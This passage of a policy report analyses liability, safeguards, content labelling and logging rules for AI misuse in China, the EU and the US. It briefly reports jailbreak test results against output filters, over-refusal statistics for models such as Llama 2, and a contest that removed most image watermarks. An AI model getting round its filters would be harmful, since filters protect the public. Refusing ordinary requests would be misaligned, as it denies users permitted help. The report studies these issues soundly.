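| Fake picture of a hospital fire | Not liable | The user made the false claim, and usually nobody has a loss to sue over |
| Doctored refund photograph | Not liable | The user committed the fraud, and the seller lost only money |
| Invented citation in a court filing | Not liable | The person who signed it had a duty to check |
| Celebrity's face in an unlabelled advertisement | Usually not liable | The advertiser used the likeness; the tool has other purposes |
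| False accusation by a chatbot against a real person | At risk | Section 230 probably doesn't apply, but the victim must prove fault and often harm |
| Famous character drawn from a short prompt | At risk | The developer may have made the copy itself |
| Sexual image of a real person | At serious risk | Design claims and new state laws |

A developer can lose its protection in any of the first four rows by promoting the misuse. A photo editor advertised with "damage photos that get your money back" would no longer look like a general tool, and the FTC could act against the advertisement without waiting for a seller to sue.

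The results in the first three rows are mostly right, but not when a developer learns of an easy fix and ignores it. If someone warned an American developer about the one-tap "rotten fruit" effect, the developer could probably delete the message and owe nothing. A state could close this gap with a duty like the one in Article 14 of China's Interim Measures, narrowed to reports of fraud, though the White House's proposal might well prevent this.

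## Which safeguards to require

A developer that learns people are abusing its one-tap "rotten fruit" effect could remind users that its terms forbid fraud, mark the pictures, cap how many each account can make, delete the effect or demand identification from everyone. Some of these steps would hardly bother honest customers, while others would drive many of them away. A drafter should therefore require the least burdensome safeguard that deals with most of the harm, and it helps to know how each one fails before choosing.

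### From warnings to identity checks

Terms of use and warnings are the cheapest safeguards. A warning can stop a careless user from relying on an invented answer, and terms that forbid fraud give the company grounds to close an account. Neither stops a liar, such as the man in Hunan, who knew that his durians weren't rotten. Warnings also take up users' time. If a tool with 10 million requests a day shows a notice that takes one second to read, its users spend nearly 2,800 hours a day reading it, at least until they learn to ignore it. They would probably keep reading a warning for longer if it appeared only with certain questions, such as those about court cases.

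Labels inform the audience rather than the user. In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guest house in Lanzhou, posted an AI video of his "new Maybach". He owned a van worth less than a tenth as much. People congratulated him, and "old friends" telephoned to ask for loans, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). A label would have prevented the misunderstanding. But labels spoil some lawful work, such as an illustration for a client, and anyone who means to deceive will try to crop them off. Christiansen also concluded in a master's thesis, *To what extent are the transparency obligations of Art. 50(2) and (4)* (2026), that a label can't restore the privacy of a woman in a fake sexual image.

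A rate limit caps how much one account can make in a given time, so it works against high-volume misuse but does little to stop single acts. Under a cap of 100 posts a day per account, the suspects in Shanghai who put out 700,000 false posts about car sales would have needed 70 accounts for 100 days. A small charge above a free quota might have worked better. They earned about 0.11 yuan a post, so a charge of 0.15 yuan a post would have made the business unprofitable, while a student who went ten posts over the quota would have paid 1.5 yuan. No sensible cap would have stopped the man in Hunan, who needed only a hundred or so pictures. A cap mostly burdens heavy lawful users such as design studios, and people who run a downloaded model can avoid it.

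An output filter checks text or pictures before the customer receives them. It works best when the content itself is unlawful, as with a sexual image of a real person. In early 2025, Anthropic published unusually complete figures for filters against questions about weapons of mass destruction. In 10,000 test attempts to get around the model's limits, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised computing costs by 23.7%. A tool with 10 million requests a day would refuse 38,000 more of them daily, which is a minor drawback if the filter keeps weapons recipes from people but a major one if it only stops a few thousand fake reviews.

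A model decides whether to refuse from the request alone, before there is any result to check. Harmless and harmful requests can be worded alike, so mistakes are common. XSTest, a test from 2023, contains 250 harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which is routine in programming. Meta's Llama 2 model fully refused 38% of them with its original system prompt. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.38%, because Llama 2 is an old model and the researchers chose questions likely to cause mistaken refusals. But companies can choose how cautious to make their models, and heavy liability would push them towards refusing more. Determined users would reword the request or use another tool.

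Banning an account restricts only its holder. Bans hurt people who want an audience more than they hurt refund cheats, who lose little by opening a new account. The drawback is that the company bans some people by mistake, and a trader who sells through an account can lose their income.

Identity checks are the most burdensome safeguard because every user has to complete one to find the few who misuse the tool. If a tool has 2 million users and each check takes three minutes, users would spend 100,000 hours on checks, worth $1 million at $10 an hour. The checks would have to prevent 50,000 false refund claims of $20 each to offset that time alone. They would also create a store of identity documents that could be stolen, and exclude people who have no documents or have good reason not to show them. Some cheats would use another person's details. The main benefit is a record that ties an output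 to a person.

### China's labelling rules, step by step

China has gone further with labels than any other large jurisdiction. Its Labelling Measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and give a duty to everyone who handles an AI-made file between the model and the viewer. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English text of the rules, sets out these steps:

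1. The AI service adds labels. An explicit label, such as a caption on a picture, is compulsory where the public might otherwise be confused. An implicit label is compulsory in every file. It sits in the metadata and gives the service's name or code and a reference number.
2. App stores ask each app's operator whether the app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling materials.
3. Platforms check each upload and add a notice of their own, in one of three grades.
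4. Users declare AI-made content when they publish it.
5. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

The platform's notice depends on the strength of the evidence.

| What the platform finds | What its notice tells viewers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the file | The content is AI-made |
| No implicit label, but the user declares AI | The content may be AI-made |
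| Neither, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the content is AI-made |

Users can ask a service for a file without the explicit label. The service may agree if its terms make the user responsible for labelling, and it must then keep a record. The implicit label stays in the file.

If everyone had followed these steps, Niu's fake hospital fire would have carried a caption from the mini-program, a label in the metadata, Niu's own declaration and a notice from the video platform. Any of these might have ended the rumour. But if Niu had cropped off the caption and posted a screenshot, the platform would have had to rely on Niu's honesty or its own ability to spot a fake.

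Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at the Cyberspace Administration, explained the design of China's labeling rules in an article that appears in English in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The drafters knew that an invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture itself, is more robust than metadata, but they chose metadata because many small websites couldn't handle watermarks. They also tried to keep explicit labels from annoying people. For example, an audio clip can include a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code instead of a spoken warning.

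Yu Yonghe wrote that the rules don't require platforms to detect AI content, but the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL) reads them as requiring it. The text supports Yu Yonghe on the third grade, because the duty for that grade begins only once a platform has detected something. This creates an odd incentive, since a platform with a poor detector has fewer notices to add than one with a good detector, and breaks no rule.

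### How China's rules have worked

Compliance appeared to be quick. In the first four months, major AI services labelled more than 150 billion items and major platforms added notices to more than 220 million, according to Yu Yonghe. These totals don't show how many AI-made posts went unlabelled. In an official survey one month after the start, 60% of respondents thought the labels helped them recognise AI content.

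In February 2026, Chinese regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The violations included invented incidents and impersonations of public figures. Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) reported that this was the first major enforcement action the regulator had disclosed under the rules. Rednote users publish 543,000 new posts in less than an hour and a half.

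Regulators then turned to the services themselves, penalising three ByteDance apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina, in April for failing to label content properly, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that the companies received inquiries, correction orders and warnings, and that the regulator also penalised the individuals responsible. In May the authorities removed more than 98,000 accounts over unlabelled content, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

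By 2 September a wider campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. App stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had begun rechecking apps already on sale, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). People in China made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, so the campaign reached a small fraction of what circulates, though most clips presumably break no rule.

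OCPL's review, written after nearly ten months, describes gaps in the labelling system. Dreamina turned the exemption for unlabelled files into a paid feature, giving free users pictures with a visible mark and subscribers pictures without one. The overseas version of ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 adds no visible mark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN, which disguises their location. Selling unmarked files is more defensible than it sounds because a subscriber's payment leaves a record, but the people who most want unmarked fakes are also the most willing to pay for them.

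The implicit label was meant to identify such files, but a screenshot, a format conversion or an upload to another site can remove the metadata. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao also offer to remove visible marks, despite the ban on removal tools. A researcher for the newsletter ChinaTalk still found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote in February 2026, and OCPL found more there and on WeChat in June.

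Platforms can also mistake human work for AI output. Rednote and Weibo users complained that the platforms had flagged posts they had written themselves in a popular style. Digital artists have started livestreaming their work to prove that a person made it. A wrong flag can shrink an artist's audience, because Rednote adds missing labels itself and restricts the reach of posts whose creators didn't declare AI use, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026).

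### Article 50 in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides labelling duties between providers and deployers. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-made images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt, so a shop can brighten a photograph of a sofa without the file being marked. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, with a lighter form of disclosure for artistic and satirical works. Deployers must also disclose AI-made text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

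The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) show how this works in advertising. A company that makes a deepfake of a celebrity for an advertisement in the EU is a deployer and must disclose the deepfake, even if it is based outside the EU. A company that orders an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer.

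The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) reports that providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, a compromise between the February 2027 date the Commission wanted and the early November date Parliament wanted. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that providers who fail to mark can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

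Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, described in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that the code is the only framework the Commission has endorsed for this purpose and that companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny. OCPL found that the code discusses error rates and how well marks survive alteration but sets no numerical thresholds. A regulator who considers a mark inadequate will therefore have to argue the point case by case.

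The EU's "robust" standard is higher than China's, since a label that disappears in a screenshot can hardly be called robust. But the EU places duties on fewer parties. Private users don't have to declare AI-generated content, and a platform that only distributes other people's content isn't a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks, but the AI Act doesn't oblige them to. Very large platforms may have to do more under the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the ways to reduce serious risks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that Article 50 also doesn't expressly apply to general-purpose models, as opposed to systems built on them. That may leave a downloadable model without any marks.

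### Voluntary standards and California's law

No federal law in the United States requires AI companies to mark what their models produce. Many follow a voluntary standard, C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera, an editing program or an AI service that uses the standard attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made or changed a file. If anyone then alters the file or the record, the signature no longer matches.

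A valid C2PA record is good evidence of a picture's origin, but taking a screenshot removes the record, so its absence proves nothing. The standard also depends on platforms to read and display the record. In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labels* reported that an audit of three AI generators and five social media platforms had found multiple gaps in labelling.

California has made part of this compulsory. Its AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers passed in 2024 and amended in 2025 to start on 2 August 2026, covers companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and must offer the public a free tool to check for it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that licenses its model must require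 the licensee to keep the disclosure working, and must withdraw the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it.

The company must also offer a visible label, but the user decides whether to include it. This choice suits illustrators but does not stop deception, since someone faking a flood will decline the label. The hidden disclosure matters more, and the 2025 amendment makes it more useful by giving platforms duties too. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must tell users when a file contains provenance data that follows a recognised standard, and they may not knowingly remove that data. This fills a gap in the EU's rules.

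### How well the marks survive

| Mark | After a screenshot | What else removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible caption | Stays | Cropping, or a tool that paints over it |
| Ordinary metadata | Lost | Conversion, editing software, some uploads |
| Signed C2PA record | Lost | The same |
| Invisible watermark | Usually stays | Strong compression, or redrawing the picture with another model |

Invisible watermarks last longest in ordinary use, but a skilled attacker can remove them. The winning team in a 2024 removal contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference removed 95.7% of the watermarks from the test images with almost no loss of quality. Text is harder to mark, because short answers have few places to hide a pattern and paraphrasing destroys it. Google found no meaningful difference in users' ratings when it tested watermarking on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot.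 When Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text, experts rejected the concern that watermarking makes writing worse, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

For low-stakes misuse, a mark doesn't have to withstand skilled attempts to remove it. Someone faking a photograph for a 160-yuan refund probably won't spend an evening removing it. If shops checked the files they receive, and enough cheats were careless that the shops caught 30% of faked claims instead of 1%, the penalty needed to deter a single claim would fall from 16,000 yuan to a little over 530. The mark can also name the service without identifying the user.

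### When most flags are wrong

Once the marks are gone, a platform has to judge the picture itself. OCPL reports that commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-made images but only 55% on images that AI had partly edited. This gap matters because partial edits are often the deceptive part of an image. In one Chinese case, to show that a fire hazard had been cleared, someone submitted a photograph with two parked vehicles edited out.

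Suppose users upload a million pictures to a platform and 5% of them are AI-made. A detector that catches 91% of the AI pictures and wrongly flags an assumed 5% of the human ones would flag 45,500 AI pictures and 47,500 human ones. More than half of the flags would be wrong, because human pictures outnumber AI ones by 19 to 1. If the detector caught only 55% of the AI pictures, it would flag 27,500 of them and miss 22,500, while still wrongly flagging 47,500 human pictures.

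Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, measured overall accuracy on an even mix of real and AI-edited images, where guessing would score 50%. The share of fakes caught fell from 83% to 10%, while few real photographs were flagged. In *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025), a commercial detector recognised 55 of 100 partly edited images.

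*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) was a tougher test of 24 systems, using 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. General-purpose AI models did better on average than specialised image detectors. Their rate of wrong flags averaged 5.6%, close to the assumed 5%. Applied to the same million uploads, the results are as follows.

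| Detector | AI pictures caught | Human pictures wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example at 91% | 91% | 5% | 45,500 | 47,500 | 49% |
| Example at 55% | 55% | 5% | 27,500 | 47,500 | 37% |
| General-purpose models, average | 52% | 5.6% | 25,900 | 52,800 | 33% |
| Specialised image detectors, average | 28% | 11.6% | 13,800 | 110,200 | 11% |
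| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall | 60% | 1.6% | 30,000 | 14,900 | 67% |

Fakes that fool the public are harder to spot than the average AI picture, so a platform would probably do somewhat better than these figures suggest. Combining detectors may not help much, though, because they tend to miss the same pictures. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors returned "real". General-purpose models also rely on the surrounding post. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 images to remove captions and other text, Gemini's detection rate on them fell from 78% to 60%.

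Compression makes detection less reliable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined five detectors, which together got 106 of 2,000 images wrong. The errors clustered on heavily compressed files, the kind people share on social networks. *Seeing Is Not Believing*, by the technology company Succinct, tested seven commercial services on fake receipts, delivery proofs and damaged goods, and found that they worked under controlled conditions but had significant limitations overall.

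Even a correct flag may not show that a photograph is misleading. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested detectors on photographs with cosmetic AI edits and on photographs whose meaning AI had changed. One service was the most likely to flag the cosmetic edits, and another was the most likely to pass the seriously altered photographs as real. A shop that rejects every flagged photograph would turn away customers whose phones had only sharpened the picture.

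The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the flag leads to. Suppose a "suspected AI" notice costs a human creator $0.10 in annoyance, and a cut in reach costs $5. With 47,500 wrong flags, the notices would cost $4,750 and the cuts $237,500. Cutting reach would then be worthwhile only if each correct flag prevented more than about $5.20 of harm at the 91% catch rate, or about $8.60 at 55%. Most AI pictures are jokes, pets and decorations that do no harm, so cutting reach automatically is hard to justify.

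Detectors are much more useful on posts that viewers have already reported. If viewers report 1,000 pictures and half are AI-made, a detector that catches 55% of AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 5% of the others gives 275 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so 92% of its flags are correct. A platform could reasonably limit the spread of the flagged pictures while a person checks them, but it should not ban anyone based on a flag alone.

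### What to require for small wrongs

Hosted tools that make realistic pictures, audio or video should add hidden labels by default, since honest users barely notice them. Platforms should have to read and preserve these labels, which California will require but the EU doesn't. Tools should also add a visible label by default, but let users with an ordinary reason remove it without paying extra. Other safeguards should depend on the type of misuse.

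| Misuse | Worth requiring | Out of proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Fake disaster picture | Labels; a quick notice on disputed posts | Refusing to draw floods and fires |
| Faked refund photograph | Hidden labels that shops can read; marking or removing purpose-built effects | Refusing all pictures of damaged goods |
| Unlabelled celebrity avatar | Disclosure by the seller; action on complaints | Consent from everyone in every picture |
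| Careless reliance on a chatbot | Specific warnings and links to sources | Refusing legal or medical questions |
| Mass-produced rumours | Caps or small charges; bans for repeat offenders | Identity checks for every user |
| Copied cartoon character | A filter for that character after a complaint | Screening for every character ever drawn |

Intimate images justify much stronger safeguards. If each image does $500 of harm, the filter in the earlier example would pay for itself by stopping 110 of them a day, and refusing a doubtful request does very little harm by comparison. For milder misuse, a service could require identity checks only for accounts that want to exceed its caps. The student and the hobbyist would stay anonymous, while a company that wants 700,000 posts would have to give its name.

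The cheapest safeguard against refund fraud may be for shopping platforms, without any help from AI companies, to make customers photograph the goods inside the platform's own app, so that nobody can edit the picture first. This takes an honest customer a few seconds. A cheat could still photograph a screen showing a fake picture of rotten durians, but that is clumsier and may leave visible traces. If customers have already thrown the fruit away, the platform should accept an ordinary photograph after a closer look.

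## What to log, for how long, and who may see it

A shopping platform that rejects a faked photograph of rotten durians knows who sent it, because it has the order and the delivery address. Network Rail had only a faked picture of a damaged bridge, which many people had already passed on, so nobody could have punished its maker, however large the fine. When no record links an output to an account, a victim or regulator can pursue only the company that supplied the tool or spread the picture. That company must then take responsibility for what a stranger did, or protect itself by refusing similar requests from everyone.

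Shop and platform records can link a fake to a person without records from the AI tool. Niu posted the fake hospital fire from a platform account, which was probably enough for the police to find the person behind it. Records from the tool add most when a fake comes from a throwaway account, or when the sender is known but insists that the photograph is genuine. A drafter should ask what a new log would add to the records shops and platforms already hold.

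### From a number in the file to a full transcript

A *content number*, like the reference number in China's implicit labels, ties a file to a service. A Chinese technical guide sets out the label's fields for common image formats, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content*. The fields identify the service that made the picture and the platform that spread it, and hold each company's own number for the file, so an investigator may have two companies to ask. No worldwide system of such numbers exists, according to *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* from IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news organisations. This makes it harder for a shop to check a photograph, but it also means that a stranger who reads the number learns nothing about the user, unless the service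 uses the account name as the number.

A *link record* ties the number to an account, like the audit trail in the proposal to treat model owners as landlords. About 200 bytes is enough to store the number, the account, the time, the function used and a *fingerprint*, a short code that is computed from the picture and changes little after compression or a screenshot. The fingerprint protects people from false accusations. Anyone can copy the number from an innocent user's cartoon into the metadata of a fake picture of a flood, but that picture won't match the fingerprint stored under the number.

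Fingerprints are much less reliable for finding an account when the file has lost its number. Suppose a comparison wrongly matches one unrelated picture in a million. A search through 180 days of records from a tool with 10 million outputs a day would produce about 1,800 wrong matches, and if the service had kept no pictures, nobody could tell which match was right. An invisible watermark that carries the number works better for screenshots, and Article 5 of the AGORA text of the Labelling Measures encourages services to add one.

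Even a correct link record identifies only an account, and someone other than the account holder may have been using the phone. The person who made a picture may also not be the one who lied about it, as with the pictures of the buried boy in Tibet.

Under *full storage*, the service keeps every prompt and every result. Only this design can show what the user wanted, as Dong's prompts did in the Shehong case. But users usually have their own copy of a conversation, and the man who sued over the false university campus relied on what the chatbot had told him. A service could instead keep only an exact fingerprint of each conversation and use it to check any transcript a user produces. Short prompts are easy to guess from a fingerprint, so the service would need to mix in a random value that it stores only with the user's copy.

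| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content number | Which service made the file | Who asked for it | Nothing about a person |
| Link record | Which account made the file, and when | What the user asked for and who published the result | Who used the tool, when and how often |
| Full storage | The request and the result as well | Who published the result | Everything users typed, uploaded or received |

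Storage is cheap whether a company keeps only link records or every output. For a tool with 10 million outputs a day, link records of 200 bytes each take up 2 gigabytes a day, or 360 gigabytes over 180 days. If each output is a 1-megabyte image, storing them all takes 10 terabytes a day, or 1.8 petabytes over the same period. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, the link records would cost about $7 a month and the images $36,000. Storing the images would cost about $1,200 a day, compared with $30,000 a day to run the image filter in the earlier example. The cost of storage alone will therefore not stop companies from keeping everything.

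### China ties accounts to identities

The Chinese government's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* cover tools that generate or alter text, pictures, sound and video. Article 9 requires services to verify their users' identities, which they can do with a mobile number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service. Services may not let unverified users publish through them.

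A mobile number can identify a user because the phone company has checked the customer too. Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law, in the English text from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires people to give true identity information when they sign up for a phone line, publish information online or use instant messaging. An investigator can trace the content number to an account, the account to a phone number and the phone number to a named person. Article 30 requires network operators to give the police technical support in criminal investigations.

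Chinese law sets several duties to keep records, and they differ in what triggers them.

| Rule | When it applies | What the company must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 | Always | Logs of how the network runs and of security incidents | At least six months |
| Labelling Measures, Article 9 | A user asks for a file without a visible label | "Relevant logs" | At least six months |
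| Interim Measures, Article 14 | The service discovers that a user is breaking the law | Records of the case, which it must also report | Not stated |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 49 | An operator finds banned information that users have published | Records of the case, which it must also report | Not stated |

The general duty in Article 23 predates generative AI. It was Article 21 until the amended law took effect in January 2026, according to Eduverse's *Cybersecurity Law, as amended 2025*. It concerns running a network, and its wording does not require chatbot companies to store conversations.

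The rule on unlabelled files is the best of the four. An illustrator can get an unlabelled picture, the service has a record if the illustrator turns out to be a hoaxer, and users who accept the label avoid the extra record. The rule's weakness is that the Measures don't define "relevant logs". A log of the request that left out the account or the content number might seem to comply, but it wouldn't help an investigator.

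The same body of law also limits what services may keep. Article 11 of the Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) bars providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and from unlawfully keeping prompts and usage records that identify a user. Providers must also respond promptly to requests to delete personal information. Other rules set minimum retention periods, but these provisions set no maximum. A cautious company will probably keep its logs too long, because it is easier to prove that logs were deleted too early than that they were kept too long.

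Identity checks help explain how Chinese police can find the author of a rumour so quickly, but they also remove anonymity for everybody, including people who give honest warnings, as Li Wenliang did. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law lets authorities use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose. This limit is sound, but it doesn't cover information that the police obtain in a criminal investigation.

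### The EU logs hiring software, not image editors

The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers for the logs they control. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so these duties will not apply to most such systems before December 2027.

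A company that uses an AI system to rank job applicants will have to keep logs under these articles, but the operator of an image editor that people use to fake floods won't, because an ordinary image editor isn't high-risk. The logs are meant to help the provider and the authorities see whether a system is working safely, so the logs could show that hiring software marked down older applicants but not who had misused it. Article 50's labelling duty doesn't ensure that misuse can be traced either, because a mark can show that AI made a picture without giving the picture a unique number.

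The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies keep logs. A company needs a lawful reason to hold personal data, may collect only what that reason requires and must delete the data once it is no longer necessary. Preventing abuse can be a lawful reason if it outweighs the users' interests. A link record counts as personal data even without a name, since the company can match the account to a person. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so a provider that keeps records for six months has to be able to explain why three would not be enough.

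In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a French scheme that used internet addresses to identify people who shared copyrighted files. The court allowed the authorities to match addresses to names, even for minor offences, on condition that internet companies stored identity data strictly apart from other data, so that nobody could draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. The ruling concerns internet providers, but the same separation suits AI tools. A service can keep names in one database and the records linking files to accounts in another, and combine them only when someone has shown a reason to ask about a particular file.

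Recital 12 of Regulation 2026/1744 comes closest to encouraging logs for general tools. It suggests that providers could track and report misuse of systems they run, but it imposes no duty to do so and makes any tracking subject to privacy law. It also concerns only intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and a recital can't supply the legal basis that the GDPR requires. A company that relied on it to store ordinary conversations, such as those about gardening, would have a weak legal position. The safer reading is that a provider may keep records of requests that its filters or users have flagged, for long enough to correct the fault.

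Access to user data across borders has been slow. OpenAI serves people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, and OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) says that this company needs an order authorised by an Irish judge. Police elsewhere must use diplomatic or similar channels, which they are unlikely to do over a $20 refund. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let authorities in one member state order certain online services in another to produce data directly. Authorities can ask who a user is in connection with any crime, but can generally obtain content only for offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. It is unclear whether every chatbot falls under these rules, but setting a higher threshold for content than for identity is a good model.

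### The United States leaves it to the companies

No general American law requires an AI company to record what its users create. Even California's rule on hidden disclosures doesn't require a record of who asked for a file. Each company therefore decides what to keep, and the police and opposing lawyers request those records.

OpenAI keeps a consumer's ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then normally erases them within 30 days, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). After 30 days, it usually removes the prompts and results of business customers who connect their own products to its models, and it has agreements with some of them to store nothing. OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and completed nearly all of them at least in part, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026).

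Someone who fakes a refund photograph can therefore delete the conversation that evening, and the evidence will probably be gone within a month. American law lets the police prevent this by asking the company to preserve the account's records for 90 days, renewable once for another 90, while they seek a warrant. But the police have to name the account, and they often won't know which one it is unless the file contains a content number.

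### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, asked a federal court in New York to stop the company from deleting ChatGPT's output. They wanted evidence of how often the chatbot had reproduced their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused a blanket order and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted.

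On 13 May 2025, the judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025), even when a user had asked for deletion or privacy law required it. A few days later, the judge refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

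The order covered free and paid consumer accounts and business customers without a no-storage agreement, but not the enterprise and education versions of ChatGPT. It ran for four and a half months, until the two sides agreed to end it as of 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) lets OpenAI delete new conversations again but requires it to keep those already saved, except requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving the output of accounts linked to a long list of websites named by the publishers. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced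 a filter against copying.

The judge's concern was reasonable, since a plaintiff can't prove copying from records that the defendant destroys every month, and the publishers had argued that many conversations had been deleted. But the order froze the private conversations of a vast number of people uninvolved in the dispute, including some who had deleted them on purpose. A random sample with names removed might have answered most of the publishers' question. The lesson for drafters is that a court can override a promise to delete, but the order had no effect on customers whose data OpenAI had never stored.

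### Warrants for prompts

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data came to light in October 2025. Homeland Security agents wanted to identify the administrator of several hidden websites that carried child sexual abuse material. The administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared some prompts and answers. The agents didn't know which account was involved, so they gave OpenAI two distinctive prompts with their responses and asked who had entered them. OpenAI answered with a spreadsheet, according to Pfefferkorn's Stanford blog post *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025). The case is *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

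The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Racovsky (2026) reports in *ChatGPT como testigo* that by August 2026 The Washington Post had found at least twelve American cases in two years, both criminal and civil, that used chatbot records.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the police need a warrant for prompts and answers under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits what online services may disclose. Courts have long treated search engine queries as the content of a communication, and chatbot prompts are hard to distinguish from them. Under its policy, OpenAI gives American police names, email addresses and payment details in response to a subpoena, which is easier to get than a warrant, but requires a warrant for conversations. It normally tells the user before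 disclosing anything. Private parties can also make requests under a process that OpenAI (2026) published in April. If the Act does cover chatbots, a cheated seller could probably use this process to learn an account holder's name, but not to read the conversation.

The Maine warrant worries privacy lawyers because it sought to identify a person from the words. It was narrow, since only one account was likely to match two long and unusual answers. A broader warrant could cover everyone who had requested a picture of a burning hospital, including film students and novelists. Such requests can become common quickly. Warrants for every phone near a crime scene grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, before it changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply.

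In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the police need a warrant to get a person's location data from Google. It left the lower courts to decide whether a warrant that starts from a place rather than a suspect is specific enough, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. It is therefore still unclear how judges will treat similar searches of prompts. Content numbers would reduce the need for such searches, because an officer who has a fake picture with a number in it can ask about that one file, and the company doesn't have to search anybody's conversations.

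### Innocent users recorded, abusers traced

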